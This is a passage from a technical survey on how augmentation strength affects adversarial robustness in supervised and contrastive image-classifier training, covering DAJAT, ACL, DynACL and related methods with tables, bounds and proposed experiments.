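| WideResNet-34-10 | With AutoAugment | 53.99 | 48.98 |

AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.9 points for the small network and 1.6 for the large one, while clean accuracy barely changed. The networks learned to resist attacks on strongly augmented images, but this was of limited use on ordinary test images.

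To explain this, Addepalli and colleagues treat augmented images and test images as two different datasets. They start from a general bound on the error of a classifier f that is trained on one dataset and tested on another:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f) \le \mathrm{err}_{\text{aug}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{aug}, \text{test}) + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the network's error on augmented images, including ones it did not see in training. The second measures how far augmented images differ from test images, in ways a network of this type could detect. The last, λ, is the smallest total error that one network of this type could achieve on both kinds of images.

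Augmentation can lower the first term because more varied training images reduce overfitting. But strong augmentation also increases the distance d, and it makes the training task harder, which can raise both the first term and λ if the network is too small. Augmentation helps only if the benefit from reduced overfitting outweighs these increases.

Adversarial training makes this balance less favourable. The network has to classify each image correctly and keep its prediction the same under every small perturbation, which uses up capacity. This explanation fits the DeepMind results, where CutMix lowered clean accuracy in small networks but raised it in large ones. It fits the AutoAugment results less well, since the larger network lost almost as much robustness as the smaller one.

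Addepalli and colleagues also argue that attacks widen the distance between augmented and test images. An attack alters pixels, and two pictures of the same object can have very different pixels. The researchers measured the distance using the features of a pretrained network. A higher score means the two sets of images are less alike.

| Compared with unaugmented images | Before attack | After attack |
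|---|---|---|
| Padded crops and flips | 24.02 | 33.41 |
| AutoAugment | 37.62 | 43.75 |

AutoAugment images are further from the originals in both columns, as the argument requires. But the attack increased the distance by 9.4 for padded crops and only 6.1 for AutoAugment. The measurements therefore support the claim that strong augmentation moves images away from the test set, but not the claim that attacks add more distance when augmentation is strong. The bound doesn't resolve the question because nobody has calculated its terms for these networks, and Addepalli and colleagues present their account as a conjecture.

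### Separate layers for strong augmentation

Their remedy, DAJAT, trains on both simple and strong augmentations of every image but lets the network process them slightly differently. In the main version, each image appears once with padded crops and flips and twice with AutoAugment added. Training attacks each of the three versions separately. For T strongly augmented versions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T+1}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(x_{\text{base}}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(x_{\text{auto}(t)})\Big] + \mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x_{\text{base}}), f(x_{\text{auto}(1)}), \dots, f(x_{\text{auto}(T)})\big)$$

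Here x_base is the simply augmented image, and each x_auto is a strongly augmented one. L_TR is the TRADES loss, which adds the ordinary classification loss on an image to a penalty for changing the prediction under attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(x) = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\tilde{x}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the label y, KL measures how much two predictions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The attacked image x̃ must stay within the perturbation budget. The final term of the DAJAT loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), averages how much each version's prediction differs from the mean prediction. It is zero when the network makes the same prediction for every version, so it encourages consistent predictions.

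The strongly augmented images have their own batch-normalization layers, much as attacked images do in ACL. All other weights are shared. At test time, the network uses only the batch-normalization layers for simple augmentation, which have adapted to images that resemble the test set. The extra layers add 0.05% to the parameter count during training and nothing afterwards.

These separate layers substantially improve robust accuracy. With three AutoAugment versions per image, a ResNet-18 reached 51.81% under GAMA with separate layers but only 43.57% with shared ones. Removing the consistency term as well reduced robust accuracy to 4.20%. Sharing layers had a smaller effect on a WideResNet-34-10 trained with two AutoAugment images, which scored 53.86% with shared layers and 57.22% with separate ones. The WideResNet with separate layers scored only 44.45% when tested using the layers for strong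 augmentation.

DAJAT also averages the weights and gradually raises the perturbation budget during training. The next table compares its accuracy under AutoAttack with that of a strong TRADES baseline that also uses weight averaging, each trained for 200 epochs.

| Dataset | Network | TRADES baseline | DAJAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 51.45 | 52.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.17 | 57.81 |
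| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 25.97 | 27.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.68 | 31.85 |

The gains range from 1.1 to 3.2 points and are larger for the larger network. Clean accuracy rose more, by about 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 9 on CIFAR-100. In a shorter comparison on CIFAR-100, doubling the width of the WideResNet increased DAJAT's advantage under AutoAttack from 1.71 to 2.72 points.

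The method helped even more on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 128×128 pixels, where it raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 56.89% to 62.31%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the small amount of training data relative to the difficulty of the task. The gain on the full ImageNet is therefore hard to predict, since that dataset has many more images but also a hundred times as many classes.

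### Which changes do the damage

Addepalli and colleagues also tested individual augmentations, first directly and then as the strong augmentation in DAJAT, with one simply augmented and one strongly augmented version of each image. The figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the GAMA attack.

| Augmentation | Used directly | Used in DAJAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.20 | 41.71 |
| Padded crops and flips | 50.00 | 51.30 |
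| Cutout | 50.14 | 51.40 |
| Colour balance | 49.87 | 51.48 |
| Sharpness | 49.85 | 50.54 |
| Colour jitter | 48.82 | 51.19 |
| AutoAugment | 48.11 | 51.23 |
| Contrast | 46.54 | 50.77 |
| Brightness | 46.42 | 50.94 |
| Mixup | 45.07 | 50.18 |
| RandAugment | 44.66 | 51.01 |
| CutMix | 41.57 | 50.90 |

When applied directly, changes to brightness or contrast lowered robust accuracy by about 3.5 points, while changes to colour balance or sharpness had almost no effect. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations, lowered it by over 5 points. So the harm from changing low-level features depends on the feature. Changes of position can also hurt, since removing rotation, shearing and shifts from AutoAugment raised robust accuracy from 48.11% to 48.80%.

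In DAJAT, every augmentation in the table except "none" reached a robust accuracy between 50% and 51.5%, but strong augmentation hardly beat a second set of padded crops and flips, which reached 51.30%. With two extra versions per image, AutoAugment had a small lead in robust accuracy (51.71% against 51.09%) and a larger one in clean accuracy (85.99% against 83.62%). Another DAJAT experiment found a larger robustness gain from AutoAugment, with 49.88% for two simple versions and 51.27% for one simple and one strong. DAJAT's separate layers clearly prevent the harm, but the robustness that strong augmentation adds is small and uncertain for a network of this size.

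None of these tests includes the crop that contrastive learning depends on. AutoAugment can shift or rotate an image, but it never enlarges a small region to fill the frame. Luo and colleagues tested such crops in supervised adversarial training, using a single number s to control the strength of all the contrastive augmentations together. The augmentation ranges from flips alone at s = 0 to the full set used in ACL at s = 1, and the settings change linearly in between. At s = 0.5, a crop keeps at least 55% of the image, colour jitter affects 40% of images by at most half the full amount, and 10% of images turn grey.

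Luo and colleagues found that aggressive augmentation made supervised networks perform worse, as it did in adversarial contrastive learning. This is the most direct evidence that the augmentations used in contrastive learning can harm adversarial training without a contrastive loss. But they varied crops, colour jitter and greyscale together, so it is unclear which caused the harm. They also apparently did not use weight averaging or separate layers for strong augmentation in this experiment, and the DeepMind and DAJAT results suggest that either could have changed the outcome.

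## What happens when augmentation strength is varied in adversarial contrastive learning?

Weakening the augmentation makes ACL encoders more robust, but only up to a point. Luo and colleagues trained ACL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at several fixed strengths. Roughly halving the default strength raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 41.79%. Supervised adversarial training reached 46.23%, so this change closed a little less than half the gap. Other researchers have varied the crops or the colours separately, and their results suggest that the crops do more harm than the colour changes.

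### The strength scale

Luo and colleagues implement the scale s as a short function that keeps the probability of a left-right flip at one half and adjusts everything else in proportion to s.

| Setting | Rule | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest crop, as a share of the image | 1 − 0.9s | 100% | 55% | 10% |
| Probability of colour jitter | 0.8s | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Largest change in brightness, contrast and saturation | 0.4s | 0% | 20% | 40% |
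| Largest hue shift, as a share of the colour wheel | 0.1s | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Probability of greyscale | 0.2s | 0% | 10% | 20% |

At every strength, the largest possible crop is the whole image. On a 32-pixel image, the smallest crop is about 24 pixels wide at s = 0.5 and 10 pixels wide at s = 1. The padded crop used in supervised adversarial training keeps at least 77% of the image, the same minimum area as s ≈ 0.26, but it doesn't enlarge what it keeps.

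Colour changes weaken faster than crops do as s falls. Both the probability and the size of the colour jitter are proportional to s, so halving s divides the average jitter by four. About 3% of positive pairs have no colour change in either view at s = 1, compared with about 29% at s = 0.5. An encoder can match those pairs by colour alone. Chen and colleagues used colour distortion to block this shortcut.

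### Results at fixed strengths

As augmentation strength fell from s = 1, the gap in robustness narrowed, but standard accuracy dropped from 79.32%. Luo and colleagues chose s = 0.5 as a rough compromise between the two, so another fixed strength might give a robust accuracy above 41.79%.

Weak augmentation harms robustness too. Luo and colleagues state on a poster about the work that medium strength can bring improvements but that going lower is detrimental. As augmentation gets stronger, robustness therefore rises and then falls, as clean accuracy does in ordinary contrastive learning, but it peaks at a milder setting. Weak augmentation also severely reduced the accuracy of ordinary contrastive learning when the researchers tested it without attacks over the same range of strengths.

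Luo and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, but a gain of 4 points is too large to be chance. Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024) ran a related method five times in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*, and robust accuracy varied by at most 0.35 points in either direction.

In the training curves, standard ACL's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack kept rising throughout training, whereas supervised adversarial training lost a good deal of robustness late on. ACL's low robustness is therefore not a case of robust overfitting, and stopping early would not have helped. In a comparison of strong, medium and weak augmentation over the course of training, the medium setting again brought only a limited gain. Luo and colleagues therefore lowered the strength during training instead of looking for a better fixed strength.

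### Limits of the experiment

Crops, jitter and greyscale all change together, as in the supervised experiment on the same scale. ACL might do best with mild crops and full colour distortion, or the reverse, but the scale includes neither combination.

The CIFAR-10 images are also tiny. The crop at s = 1 is a 10-pixel patch, but the same share of a 224-pixel photo would be 71 pixels wide and could show a recognisable wheel or ear. Strong cropping may do less harm on photos of that size, but Luo and colleagues published the full range of strengths only for CIFAR-10.

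At its default augmentation strength, ACL also trailed supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-100 by a similar margin, with 15.68% accuracy against 23.27% under AutoAttack. On STL-10 it was ahead, with 33.24% against 29.21%. STL-10 has many unlabelled images and few labelled ones, so ACL, which trains without labels, probably gained more from the extra images than it lost to the augmentation.

Network size may matter as well. Zhang, Tang and Cao added strongly augmented images to a different label-free method, which uses a separately trained clean model as a guide. Their full method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.99% to 49.22% with a ResNet-34, but lowered it from 45.31% to 45.12% with a ResNet-18. It also perturbed the network's weights during training, so these changes can't be attributed to augmentation alone. Still, a larger encoder might tolerate a higher s than the ResNet-18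 that Luo and colleagues used.

### Changing only the colours

Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, varied the colour distortion separately. Their method, BYORL, matches two views of an image without pushing other images away. It trains a network on one view to predict the vector that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for the other. The attacker perturbs the first network's view to make the prediction less accurate.

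On CIFAR-10, with a double-width ResNet-34, clean and robust accuracy both stayed fairly level at colour strengths from 0.1 to 0.5. The best strength, 0.3, beat the default of 0.5 by only 0.34 points. Gowal and colleagues followed SimCLR's colour settings, in which a strength of 0.5 allows brightness to change by up to 40%, the same as s = 1 on the scale above. Cutting the jitter to a fifth of that size therefore made little difference.

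The attack used in training mattered far more than augmentation strength. BYORL reached 1.05% robust accuracy when trained with five PGD steps, 37.88% with ten, and 43.41% with forty. Gowal and colleagues attribute such failures to gradient masking, in which a network learns to defeat a weak attack without becoming robust to stronger ones.

These results make it unlikely that colour jitter accounts for most of the 4 points that ACL gained at medium strength, although BYORL has a different loss and a larger network. BYORL had difficulty with perturbations of 8/255, and Gowal and colleagues proposed modifying the matching task for attacks this strong. They still took the small gain at 0.3 as a hint that weaker colour changes could be one way to improve the encoder.

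When labels are available, colour distortion can improve robustness. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with crops, rotation, cutout, colour distortion and blur, singly and in pairs. Adding colour distortion or cutout to random crops improved accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. Addepalli and colleagues found that, among changes to low-level features, colour balance gave the best robust accuracy, but changes to brightness or contrast, which are also part of colour jitter, were harmful when applied directly. The effect of colour distortion on a supervised network therefore seems to depend on which property changes and how the network is trained.

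### Changing the crops

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) concentrated on cropping. In one experiment, they trained an adversarial version of SimCLR on fixed-size square patches, varying the size between runs. Larger patches, which are milder crops, made the encoder more robust but less accurate on clean images. Luo and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they lowered s, but changing the crops alone is enough to produce it.

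Their main comparison was between SimCLR, which uses two crops per image, and EMP-SSL, which uses many. EMP-SSL doesn't contrast an image with others. It pulls the vector for each crop towards the average over all crops of the same image, while a second term keeps the vectors from collapsing to a single point. With C crops per image, training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C}\Big[\mathrm{Tr}\big(Z_i^{\top}\bar{Z}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\big(I + c\,Z_i Z_i^{\top}\big)\Big]$$

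Here Zᵢ contains the vectors for the i-th crop of every image in the batch, Z̄ is the average of the Zᵢ, and c is a constant. The first term is large when the vectors for an image's crops are similar, and the second is large when the vectors spread out in many directions. The adversarial version attacks each crop separately.

Ghofrani and Jamshidi trained a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. EMP-SSL's variable-size crops were 9 to 32 pixels wide, about the same range as at s = 1. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack. All rows use a linear head trained on adversarial examples.

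| Method | Views per image | Epochs | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, varied crops | 2 | 500 | 72.86 | 16.81 |
| SimCLR, fixed-size patches | 2 | 500 | 65.44 | 17.19 |
| EMP-SSL, varied crops | 16 | 30 | 76.55 | 28.49 |
| EMP-SSL, fixed-size patches | 16 | 30 | 61.00 | 16.95 |
| SimCLR, varied crops, free adversarial training | 2 | 100 | 69.97 | 30.84 |
| EMP-SSL, varied crops, free adversarial training | 16 | 6 | 71.89 | 34.94 |

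With varied crops and standard adversarial training, EMP-SSL was 11.7 points more robust than SimCLR and also more accurate on clean images. It took 530 minutes to train, compared with 934 for SimCLR. Ghofrani and Jamshidi credit the larger number of crops, but the two methods also differ in loss and number of epochs.

The last two rows cast doubt on the size of EMP-SSL's advantage. Free adversarial training processes each batch several times in a row (five in these runs) and uses every gradient to update both the perturbation and the network's weights. With the same two crops per image, it raised SimCLR's robust accuracy by 14 points, more than switching to EMP-SSL had, and EMP-SSL's lead shrank to 4.1 points. Much of SimCLR's original weakness therefore seems to come from the five-step PGD attack used in its training, which had also failed in BYORL. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet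 classes, EMP-SSL led by 2.3 points with free adversarial training (8.22% against 5.88%).

None of these encoders is very robust. With a linear head trained on clean images, SimCLR scored 1.97% under PGD and EMP-SSL scored 8.95%, whereas Luo and colleagues measured 40.44% for ACL. EMP-SSL also outperformed SimCLR under AutoAttack, scoring 26.57% to SimCLR's 12.57% with standard adversarial training and 30.14% to 27.51% with free adversarial training. But at least one of these runs needs checking, because Ghofrani and Jamshidi report 23.93% for EMP-SSL at half the perturbation budget, and a smaller budget should not lower accuracy.

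The comparison of 2 and 16 crops does not directly test Luo and colleagues' conclusion, because taking more crops from the same range doesn't make any of them milder. The two EMP-SSL rows with standard adversarial training are more informative, since they differ only in how the crops are made. Varied crops beat fixed patches by 15.6 points on clean images and 11.5 points under PGD. Each fixed patch covers a quarter of the image, so the encoder is never trained on a whole one, and Ghofrani and Jamshidi suggest that this is why the encoder does badly on whole test images. In SimCLR, however, varied crops improved only clean accuracy.

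## Why would strong augmentation reduce robustness?

Luo and colleagues attribute ACL's poor robustness to strong augmentation, which makes training images look unlike test images and can make images of different classes look the same. Other researchers emphasize the training task more, since an encoder may struggle to match two very different views when an attacker has altered both. The evidence is strongest for the mismatch between training and test images. But all three problems grow with augmentation strength, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

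### The distribution gap

ACL mostly trains an encoder to resist attacks on enlarged, recoloured patches of images, but at test time the encoder is given whole, unaugmented images. The robustness it learns may not transfer to them.

Luo and colleagues measured this distribution gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

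Here x and x′ are random images from one set, P, and y and y′ are random images from the other, Q. The kernel k measures how similar two images are. Luo and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ more. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are on average as similar between sets as within them, so the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

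They compared the CIFAR-10 test images with four versions of the training images: unaltered, attacked, augmented with padded crops and flips, and augmented with the full set of contrastive augmentations. The attack and the mild augmentation both produced small gaps between the training and test images. The full set produced a gap about six times as large as padded crops and flips did, and lowering the augmentation strength s reduced it.

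The factor of six is hard to interpret because it depends on the kernel and doesn't measure how much the difference matters to a network. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attack of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a straight-line distance of at most 1.74. The kernels had bandwidths from 10 to 50, so in their standard form even the narrowest would give the original and attacked images a similarity of at least 0.98. Yet such attacks reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, while a larger difference in pixels might be harmless.

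Luo and colleagues partly answer this objection by repeating the measurement with a perceptual similarity score, which compares images by the features that a pretrained network extracts from them. The gap again grew with augmentation strength, so comparing raw pixels does not fully explain it. But a network trained without attacks may rely on different features from a robust encoder, so this measurement is also only indirect evidence of how well robustness transfers.

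The explanation also has to account for SimCLR, which trains on the same kinds of views and still classifies whole images well. This may be because clean accuracy requires a good representation only of the test image itself. Robust accuracy is more demanding because it requires a good representation of every image within the perturbation budget, and adversarial contrastive training enforces this only around the augmented views.

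### What the Wasserstein bound shows

Luo and colleagues support the distribution-gap explanation with a theorem based on Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. It measures the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another. If c(x, x′) is the cost of changing image x into x′, the distance is

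$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(X,X') \sim M}[c(X,X')]$$

where Π(P, Q) contains every way of pairing up images from P and Q. Suppose the test distribution is at most ρ from the distribution of augmented images. Then, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}[\ell(\theta;X)] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_{\text{aug}}}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;X)] + \epsilon_n(t)$$

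$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0) = \sup_x \{\ell(\theta;x) - \gamma\,c(x,x_0)\}$$

The left side is the average loss ℓ on test images. On the right, γρ is the penalty for the distribution gap, where γ is the penalty per unit of distance. The second term is the average of φ over the n augmented training images, where φ is the loss under a kind of attack. The attacker may change an image x₀ into any other image x, but γ times the size of the change is subtracted from the loss. The last term, ε_n(t), accounts for the limited number of training images and is larger for more flexible families of networks.

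The inequality holds for every γ of at least 0. A higher price increases the first term but discourages large changes, which lowers the second. In a simple case, c is an ordinary distance and the loss rises by at most L per unit of distance. Setting γ = L then makes every change unprofitable for the attacker, so φ equals the ordinary loss and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_{\text{aug}}}[\ell] + L\rho + \epsilon_n(t)$$

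For example, with L = 0.1 and a training loss of 0.5, increasing ρ from 2 to 12 raises the bound from 0.7 to 1.7, ignoring the sampling term. The actual test loss could still be 0.5 or lower, because this is only an upper bound. Luo and colleagues write that a very large ρ guarantees poor test performance, but their theorem shows only that the guarantee of good performance gets weaker.

The left side is also a robust loss only if ℓ is defined as one. In the original work by Sinha and colleagues, the attacker moves the data by up to ρ, so the bound covers the worst case under attack. Luo and colleagues instead use ρ for the effect of augmentation, which leaves no attacker on the left side. Defining ℓ as the highest loss within the perturbation budget around each image puts the attacker back. The bound then limits how much robustness the network can lose in moving from augmented images to test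 images.

Without that change, the theorem applies equally to ordinary contrastive learning, which benefits from strong augmentation, so it can't explain why robustness should suffer more than accuracy. The measured MMD also can't be used as a value for ρ, because the MMD and the Wasserstein distance are different quantities. Sinha and colleagues warn that their bounds may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications.

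### When classes come too close together

Suppose a photo of a cat and a photo of a bird differ by at most 16 in every pixel value on the 0–255 scale. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8 can turn both into the same image, halfway between them, and no classifier can label that image correctly in both cases. A perfectly robust classifier can therefore exist only if images of different classes differ by more than twice the perturbation budget in at least one pixel value. For a budget of 8/255, they must differ by more than 16/255.

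*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart. The classifier in the proof assigns an input to the class with the nearest possible image. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

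On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart (about 54/255), and the closest test and training images from different classes are 0.220 apart. Both distances are more than three times the required 16/255. But this requirement is easy to meet, because two images are far enough apart if just one of their 3,072 pixel values differs by more than 16.

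Strong cropping can erase the difference between images from different classes. Some CIFAR-10 images contain completely black or white regions, and a small crop from such a region becomes a blank image when enlarged. Luo and colleagues augmented every training image 50 times and found that, with the set of augmentations used in contrastive learning, the smallest distance between views from different classes was close to zero. They argue that training then mixes up attacked images from different classes, and that these noisy examples distort the boundaries the network learns. Lowering the augmentation strength, s, restored the separation between classes.

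An attacker narrows the range of useful augmentation, as the earlier number-line example shows. Class A has images at 0 and 1, and class B has images at 4 and 5. Without an attacker, shifts of up to r work for any r between 0.5 and 1.5.

If an attacker can move each view by a further 0.4, the views of A and B must be more than 0.8 apart. The views of A extend to 1 + r and those of B start at 4 − r, so the gap between them is 3 − 2r, and r must be below 1.1. At r = 1.2, image 1 can produce a view at 2.2 and image 4 a view at 2.8, and the attacker can move both to 2.5. The attacker therefore shrinks the usable range of r from 0.5–1.5 to 0.5–1.1. If the attacker could move each view by 1, no value of r would work.

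The lower limit stays at 0.5 because only unattacked views count as links here. On a number line, an attack works like an extra shift, so attacked views could link images too, but on real photos a change of 8/255 is much too small to make one car look like another. If the example is a fair guide, the best augmentation strength should fall as the perturbation budget rises.

### How much do blank crops matter?

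A minimum distance can depend on a few unusual images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 50 views of each make 2.5 million views and nearly three trillion pairs from different classes. The smallest distance among them is a poor measure of how far apart a typical pair is. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. After they removed three of its 73,257 training images, a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image, the minimum distance rose to a comfortable 0.094.

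The number of close pairs is more informative. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to turn it into the lowest possible error under attack. Take k images from each of two classes and connect any two images from different classes that are within twice the budget of each other. Then pair up as many connected images as possible, using each image once. A classifier must get at least one image in each pair wrong under attack, so if there are m pairs,

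$$\text{lowest possible robust error} = \frac{m}{2k}$$

If two classes have 1,000 views each, 10 views in each class are completely black, and all other views are well separated, then m = 10 and the lowest possible error is 0.5%. If 500 views in each class are black, the lowest possible error is 25%. The minimum distance between the classes is zero in both cases.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied their method to unaugmented CIFAR-10 images of cats and horses and found the two classes very well separated when the change to each pixel is limited. Applying the same method to strongly augmented views would show whether blank crops are common enough to matter. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this kind of calculation to many classes and to losses such as cross-entropy.

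Even a high count would limit accuracy only on the augmented views. Blank images are rare in the test set, so a flexible network could misclassify them without losing much test accuracy. To explain ACL's deficit, blank crops would also have to affect the network's behavior on ordinary images, and the minimum distance can't show that they do.

Pixel distance also doesn't always reflect differences in meaning. A patch of cat fur and a patch of dog fur may differ in many pixels even when nobody could tell which animal each came from. Luo and colleagues therefore also measured distances between features from AlexNet, an older pretrained image network, using 20 views per image. The smallest distance between classes again fell as augmentation became stronger. But two identical blank crops also have identical features, so the same few odd crops could explain this result.

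Separating the classes is not enough to make a network robust. Supervised adversarial training with mild augmentation separates them well, but the network still misclassifies more than half of the test images under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods do much better on training images than on test images, and concluded that poor generalisation is part of the problem. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to getting robust classifiers to generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Removing blank crops might therefore do little to improve ACL's robustness.

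### A harder training task

Strong augmentation may also make the task too difficult to learn well. One crop of a car might show a wheel and another the windshield, and ACL's encoder has to match them even after an attack on both. If the clean views are a distance ρ apart in the encoder's representation and the attack can move each by up to η, the attacked views can be as far apart as ρ + 2η. This larger distance would replace ρ in the overlap guarantee for contrastive learning and weaken it.

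When designing ACL, Jiang and colleagues considered attacking only one view in each pair to make the encoder's task easier. Their best results came from attacking both views and adding a separate clean pair. This doesn't show whether attacking both views is too hard, because the version with one attacked view had no separate clean pair.

Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, describe a more specific conflict, which they call identity confusion. An attack on a view of one image can move its representation close to that of another image. The contrastive loss pulls the attacked view towards the clean view of its own image, but pushes that clean view away from the other image. These effects conflict because the attacked view and the other image have similar representations.

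To reduce the conflict, Yu and colleagues changed the loss so that clean views move less towards attacked views than attacked views move towards clean ones. This improved on both RoCL and AdvCL, which suggests that the conflict is real. Strong crops could plausibly make it worse, since a small patch may resemble patches of other images even before an attack. But the improvement came from changing the loss, so it doesn't show how much augmentation strength contributes to the conflict.

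The DeACL method can be used to test how much matching attacked pairs matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* because they considered combined contrastive and adversarial training a very complex optimization problem. They first train an ordinary SimCLR encoder and freeze it as a teacher. They then train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's representation of each image and to keep its own representation steady under attack. The student never has to match two attacked views or push different images apart.

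The researchers trained the student, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with mild and strong augmentation. The strong set included blur and solarization (inverting the brightest pixels) as well as crops and colour changes. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Attacked images | Clean images | AutoAttack | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | 45.31 | 80.17 |
| Mild | Strong | 34.47 | 74.85 |
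| Strong | Mild | 7.62 | 79.93 |
| Strong | Strong | 6.93 | 48.12 |

Strong augmentation of the attacked images destroyed most of the student's robustness, much as it had in AdvCL, so the harm doesn't require matching two attacked views. The third row fits the distribution-gap explanation particularly well. Its clean training images resembled the test images but its attacked ones did not, and standard accuracy barely changed while robustness collapsed. But ACL reaches 37.62% under AutoAttack with similar augmentation, so something about the DeACL set-up must have made the damage worse.

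Other DeACL results suggest that the contrastive task reduces robustness even with mild augmentation. Adding a term to the student's loss that pushes different images apart lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.31% to 34.18%. Reducing the weight decay to 10⁻⁶, the value ACL uses, lowered accuracy by a similar amount, to 34.77%. Part of ACL's deficit may therefore come from training settings that suit contrastive learning but not adversarial training. This would not explain why ACL improved when Luo and colleagues changed only the augmentation strength.

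Strong augmentation also harms supervised adversarial training. The difficulty of matching pairs can't explain that harm, because supervised training has no pairs to match, but strongly augmented images may also be harder to classify under attack. Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) consider both causes in *ProFeAT*, following DAJAT's earlier diagnosis. They show the student strongly augmented images and the teacher mildly augmented ones, to keep the training task from becoming too complex.

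### Separating the explanations

Most of this evidence is correlational. Lowering s shrinks the distribution gap, separates the classes and makes pairs easier to match, so a rise in robustness could come from any of these changes. A better experiment would keep ACL at s = 1 and change one of these factors at a time.

Researchers could test the effect of class overlap by discarding blank crops and drawing new ones. If such crops are rare, this would hardly alter the distribution gap or the average difficulty of matching a pair. A large gain in robustness would then show that a few inseparable images substantially reduce it.

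To test the effect of difficult pairs, researchers could cut both attacked views from the same region of the image and vary only the colours. The views in a pair would then be much more alike, but each view would follow the same distribution as before, so the distribution gap and the overlap between classes would not change. The clean pairs should keep their separate crops so that the encoder still learns useful features. Higher robustness would suggest that difficult pairs were reducing it.

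The distribution gap is easier to test by changing the test images. Researchers could attack both ordinary and strongly augmented test images and compare encoders trained at s = 1 and s = 0.5. If the gap is the main problem, the s = 1 encoder should be more robust than the s = 0.5 encoder on strongly augmented images and less robust on ordinary ones. Supervised networks trained with AutoAugment showed this pattern in the DAJAT experiments. If the s = 1 encoder did worse on both, the distribution gap could not be the main cause, because the encoder would have failed to become robust even on the kind of images it trained on.

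## Does going from strong to weak augmentation during training help?

Lowering the augmentation strength step by step during training makes ACL encoders considerably more robust than keeping it at full or medium strength. DynACL, Luo and colleagues' version of this method, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 45.04%. A short extra training stage raised it to 46.46%, about level with supervised adversarial training. But DynACL also changes the loss during training, and the published experiments don't fully separate the effects of the two changes. A later method, ASTrA, reaches similar scores with no reported augmentation schedule.

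### The schedule

DynACL keeps ACL's clean and adversarial contrastive losses and its two sets of batch-normalization layers. The main change is that the strength s now depends on the epoch t:

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \cdot \frac{K}{T}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

T is the total number of epochs, and the brackets round t/K down to a whole number. The strength s therefore stays constant for K epochs and then drops by K/T. Luo and colleagues used T = 1,000 and K = 50, so s falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs and passes through 20 levels.

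The loss follows the same timetable. ACL gives clean and attacked pairs equal weight, whereas DynACL gradually shifts weight to the attacked ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = (1 - w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + (1 + w(t))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}, \qquad w(t) = \lambda\,(1 - s(t))$$

The constant λ, the reweighting rate, is 2/3. The two weights always add up to 2.

| Epochs | Strength s | Smallest crop | Weight of clean loss | Weight of adversarial loss |
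|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 250–299 | 0.75 | 32.5% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
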